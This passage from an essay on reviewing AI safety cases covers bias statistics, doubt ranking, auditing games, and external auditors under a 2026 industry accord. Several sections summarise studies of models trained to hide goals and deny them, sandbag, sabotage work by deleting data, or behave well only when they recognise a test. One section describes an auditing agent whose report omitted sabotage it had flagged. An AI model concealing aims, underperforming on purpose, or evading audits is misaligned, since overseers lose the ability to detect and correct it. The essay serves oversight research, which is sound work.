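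Challengers may find more doubts than anyone has time to resolve. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest ranking the doubts by how much each would reduce confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to settle. This could help prevent a repeat of the Nimrod accident, where engineers recorded the fatal hazard and nobody followed it up. But a motivated developer could also use the ranking to justify postponing the worst doubt, by calling it unlikely to hold up and laborious to settle, so someone other than the developer should check the ranking.

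In a counter-case, challengers write their own structured argument, with evidence, that the safety case doesn't justify release. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case brainstormed several and developed the three most promising, which attacked its tests, its reliance on human oversight and the lack of evidence about the company's own processes. Writing a complete argument makes it harder for challengers to rely on a vague feeling that something is wrong, and it lets the developer respond step by step.

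Barrett, Fox and colleagues also tried to quantify confidence in a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, which had seven components that all had to hold. To be 95 percent confident in the overall claim, they needed to be about 99.3 percent confident in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They doubt that anyone could be that confident in judgments about uncertain future events. Independent arguments for the same claim would make the target easier to reach.

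Those figures also show how little bias it takes to mislead. If the evidence supports 97 percent confidence in each component, the overall figure should be 81 percent. An engineer who raises each estimate to 99.3 percent will report 95. Each estimate rises by only 2.3 percentage points, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would probably accept them all.

A reviewer can estimate how many doubts are still missing by comparing the developer's list with the challengers' list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and checking what share of the next catch is marked. If the developer lists 20 serious doubts, the challengers list 15, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25, so the two sides together have missed about two. If only 3 are on both lists, the estimate is 100, and they have missed about 68. The true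 number may be higher, because both sides tend to find the obvious doubts. A small overlap doesn't prove a motive, since honest people also have blind spots about their own work, so challengers are useful whichever kind of error one suspects.

### What counting can show

A safety case involves many judgment calls, such as whether to discard a run because the software crashed or whether an odd answer counts as deception. Suppose a reviewer picks out 12 that could reasonably have gone either way and finds that 11 favoured release.

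If each of the 12 calls were a coin toss, there would be 4,096 equally likely sequences. Twelve of them have exactly 11 calls in favour of release and one has all 12, so the chance of at least 11 is 13 in 4,096, or about 0.3 percent. We can be fairly confident that something other than luck was involved.

Engineers who have good reason to think a model is safe will honestly settle most doubtful cases in its favour. If they would favour release in nine calls out of ten, then in a set of 12 calls they will favour it at least 11 times about two times in three. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the count alone whether the lean came from an honest prior belief or a wish to release the model.

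The reviewer can also create a false pattern. A reviewer who chooses the 12 calls after seeing which way they went may pick the suspicious ones. A reviewer who examined 100 safety cases in which every call was a coin toss would have a 27 percent chance of finding at least one with a lean this strong.

Varying the stakes at random avoids the problem of priors but takes a lot of people. Suppose that 60 percent of assessors who know a release is waiting would call the evidence adequate, compared with 33 percent of assessors who don't know. That would be a very large bias. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent level of significance, each group needs this many people:

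n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.465 × 0.535) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.33 × 0.67)]² / (0.6 − 0.33)² ≈ 53

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are standard for that significance level and chance of success, and 0.465 is the average of the two percentages. Detecting a smaller gap, between 60 and 50 percent, would take about 390 people per group.

Six people reviewed DeepMind's safety case. If three had known the stakes and three hadn't, and three of the six had approved, all three approvals would fall in the same group by chance one time in ten. Getting 54 people in each group would take 18 such reviews, or six person-years of work at four person-months per review. A single safety case will therefore rarely reveal a motive. Reviewers would have to pool results from many cases, and they would then learn only how much the stakes affect assessors in general, while a developer's critics usually want to know more than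 that.

### Planting the answer

Reviewers can test their own methods more directly on models whose properties are already known. In a known-answer trial, one team trains some models to have a hidden property and leaves others without it, and a second team tries to find the property without knowing what the first team did. Ideally a third party trains the models, so that neither the developer nor the auditors can make the property too easy to find.

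Anthropic researchers proposed this method, which they call an auditing game, in a 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to have a goal and keep it secret, and teams of human researchers tried to identify the goal. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports results from giving the same task to AI agents. A single agent succeeded 13 percent of the time under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. These figures may overstate how well the agents perform, since the researchers had also used the task while developing the agents.

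Two of the most useful aids in the 2025 game were tools for inspecting the model's internal workings and a way to search its training data. An outside reviewer may have neither. The people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case worked mostly from published documents, so we can infer little from the game about what they could have found.

A later trial came closer to a real decision. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was a saboteur above 97 percent for each of the three saboteurs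 and below 50 percent for each harmless model.

Someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3 percent of the time, so the auditor's result is decent evidence of skill. It is weaker evidence of a high success rate, because an auditor who catches only 37 percent of saboteurs would still catch three out of three one time in 20. Anthropic's staff also both planted the saboteurs and searched for them. The auditor didn't know the answers, so wanting the method to succeed couldn't have helped him much. But his colleagues chose how hard to make the test, and they hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide.

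Auditors have done worse in trials where the property was better hidden. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors at the UK's AI Security Institute correctly classified one of five models at first and two of five later, though five models are too few to give a reliable success rate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. An AI investigator, allowed ten guesses per attempt, identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary conversation and 58 percent with the best additional tool.

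If those rates applied to real hidden aims, and audits never raised false alarms, a clean audit would lower a 10 percent chance of hidden aims to 6.7 percent if the auditor used ordinary conversation, and to 4.5 percent with the best tool. That would be useful evidence that a model has no hidden aims, but far from proof.

We don't know whether those rates apply. In Sheshadri and colleagues' trial, the investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. No one can say which of these a naturally occurring hidden aim would resemble. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found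 that auditors using only conversation did much better when a model mentioned its planted bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79), so an aim that a model never writes down could be much harder to find.

The model might also notice that it is being audited. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how hard it was to tell an automated audit from real use. Giving the auditor real codebases and instructions raised the average score from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but audits usually remained distinguishable from real use. An unrealistic test will still expose a model trained to misbehave whether or not it is being tested, but not one that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

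The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes, however, that a genuinely deceptive model could be easier to catch than one trained to underperform, because it would probably have to reason about when to underperform. Still, a developer learns more from failing a known-answer trial than from passing. If its auditors can't find a property that a colleague planted, their failure to find one in the next model is weak evidence that it isn't there.

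Known-answer trials could also test for motivated error. A third party could give a developer's assessors a series of models, some with a planted fault, and tell them that a randomly chosen subset is awaiting release. If the assessors overlook more faults in those models, their motives are affecting their work. The planted faults would serve the same purpose as the back-checks that made the Gujarat experiment so informative, by providing known answers where there would otherwise be none.

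### Auditors the companies hire

Such trials need someone to run them, and the AI companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 committed to working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

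Auditors assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. That is easier than establishing whether a model has hidden aims, because an auditor can stage an incident and check whether the systems detect it. A company could pass such an audit and still badly overstate in its safety case what its tests show.

The accord also repeats an arrangement that failed in Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. A company can therefore look for an auditor whose methods suit it, and may end up with the most lenient one even if every candidate is honest.

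The six companies could reduce this problem without a new law by agreeing to pay into a common fund, choose their auditors by lot, and have a second team repeat a random sample of each auditor's checks. Similar measures in Gujarat removed most of the difference between the auditors' reports and the back-checks. But few firms can audit an advanced AI model, and some may already do business with several of the companies.

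### AI systems as reviewers

AI reviewers could ease the shortage. A person can't repeat a known-answer trial they have already solved, but a developer can run the same AI agent hundreds of times from the same starting point. In an afternoon, the developer could tell 53 copies about the release stakes and withhold that information from another 53. This would measure how the stakes affect that AI system, but not how they affect the company's staff.

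AI reviewers also have biases. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small language model to favour a certain kind of answer, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model increasingly broke the principles and produced reasoning to justify doing so. One version trained to prefer safe options and another trained to prefer risky ones each argued that its preference fitted principles that required the opposite. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term they take from Kunda. Whether or not a model can want anything, a reviewer reading its arguments faces much the same problem as one reading a biased person's.

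A model of the same size then acted as a reviewer. In a growing number of cases, it correctly flagged an answer as breaking the principles when given the answer alone, but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. A larger model was much harder to mislead, making at most two such mistakes in 60. Today's models are far more capable than either, but they would also have to judge the reasoning of far more capable models. A sensible precaution is to have an AI reviewer assess the evidence once without the developer's argument and once with it. If the argument changes the verdict without adding any facts, a person should review the case.

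Having several copies of one model review a safety case adds less assurance than it seems to. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes how fresh copies of a model checked another copy's analysis and found real mistakes, including a false central claim. But models from the same family share assumptions and may overlook the same things, so the researchers also had a model from a different family recode 87 statements without seeing the earlier results. This precaution matters more when a developer uses its own model to review its own safety case, because the reviewer was trained by a company with a stake in the outcome.

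Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose having AI systems estimate how likely each part of a safety case is to be true. The systems would use a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates and revises them over several rounds. They value this partly because others can repeat the process and inspect the reasoning, but a repeatable process can still give the same wrong answer every time.

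Current models may lack the judgment to review a safety case. On the 92 pairs of research proposals in Baig and colleagues' benchmark, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts' preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. The margin of error was about 10 points, so even the best model may have been close to guessing. Two other leading models scored near chance, although they do very well on general tasks. Choosing between proposals isn't the same as reviewing a safety case, and the experts could be wrong, but both tasks require judging arguments that no available test can settle.

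AI systems seem better suited to searching for evidence than to reaching a verdict. In the trial with the three saboteurs, the automated agent's overall report exposed only one of them. The agent's notes on individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but the report left this out. The human auditor found that sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.
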